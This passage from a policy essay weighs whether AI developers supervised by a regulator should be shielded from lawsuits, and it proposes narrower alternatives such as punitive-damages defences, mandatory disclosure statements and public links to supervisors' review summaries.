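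But the third case also provides the best argument against a shield. The examiner may have cleared the model after a careful judgement that was wrong, or because the developer's staff seemed confident. Supervisory files would be secret, so a lawsuit might be the only way for anyone outside the agency to find out which. A shield would end the lawsuit when the public most needed an independent check on the supervisor.

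Lawsuits are a poor check on the largest harms. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the damage they might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that neither method is enough alone. A leading developer could pay $2 billion but could not pay for a pandemic. The hospitals would also have to show that the criminals could not easily have succeeded without the model, which might take years. A shield would therefore do the most damage when a harm is serious but victims can trace its cause and the company can pay for it.

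A liability shield would also impose a cost on future victims that wouldn't appear in any budget. If a developer puts the chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit at 1% a year, full protection is worth about $20 million a year to it, roughly the salary bill for the team supervising it. That might be a reasonable price for getting companies to join a voluntary scheme like Ball's, but it makes much less sense where the law already compels them to accept supervision, as it does in Europe.

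The main remaining reason for a shield is that it encourages developers to be candid with their supervisor, but there are ways to do this without preventing victims from suing. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but an injured passenger can still sue. An AI supervisor could likewise waive its own penalties for problems that developers reported promptly. Legislators could also prevent victims from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. Similarly, American courts generally don't let victims use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

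### Narrower shields

One of Ball's variants would protect developers only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers might have only a rebuttable presumption in their favour, or no special protection. The hospitals could then sue over the $2 billion attack, but victims of a $400 million attack would get nothing, even though the company could easily have paid them.

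A defence against punitive damages seems better. These damages punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim, and several states already limit them for drugs the FDA has approved. In the hospital case, victims could still recover their losses, and a developer that had been open with its supervisor would avoid the least predictable part of the damages. This rewards candour less than immunity would, so it might not persuade a reluctant company to join a voluntary scheme.

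A developer should lose any defence based on a supervisor's review if it withheld important information from the supervisor. Michigan's experience suggests that a court should decide whether this happened, without waiting for the supervisor to admit that it was misled. The developer should also have to prove what it disclosed, because it has the records.

A company that cited the supervisor's review in court would also have to let the court read the relevant file. A judge could examine the technical details in private so that the trial did not reveal how to defeat safeguards. The law would need to require the supervisor to release the file, since an agency that had overlooked the problem would have reason to withhold it.

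Developers might respond by burying examiners in documents so that they could later claim to have disclosed everything. To prevent this, legislators could count as disclosed only the problems that the developer listed in a short signed statement before the review. An engineer's memo about long conversations would then not protect the company if the memo was just one of 100,000 files and the statement did not mention it.

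Banks cannot advertise their supervisory ratings, because the ratings are confidential. US securities law also makes it illegal to present the SEC's failure to act against a company as approval. Madoff could still reassure investors by truthfully telling them that the SEC had examined him.

A complete ban on mentioning official tests would go too far, because it would conflict with SB 53's disclosure rules on outside evaluators and American courts might strike it down as a restriction on truthful speech. A narrower rule could require any developer that mentions an official review to link to the supervisor's own summary of it, including what the examiners did not check. In Madoff's case, an honest summary would have shown that the examiners looked mainly for front-running and did not confirm his trades with anyone independent.
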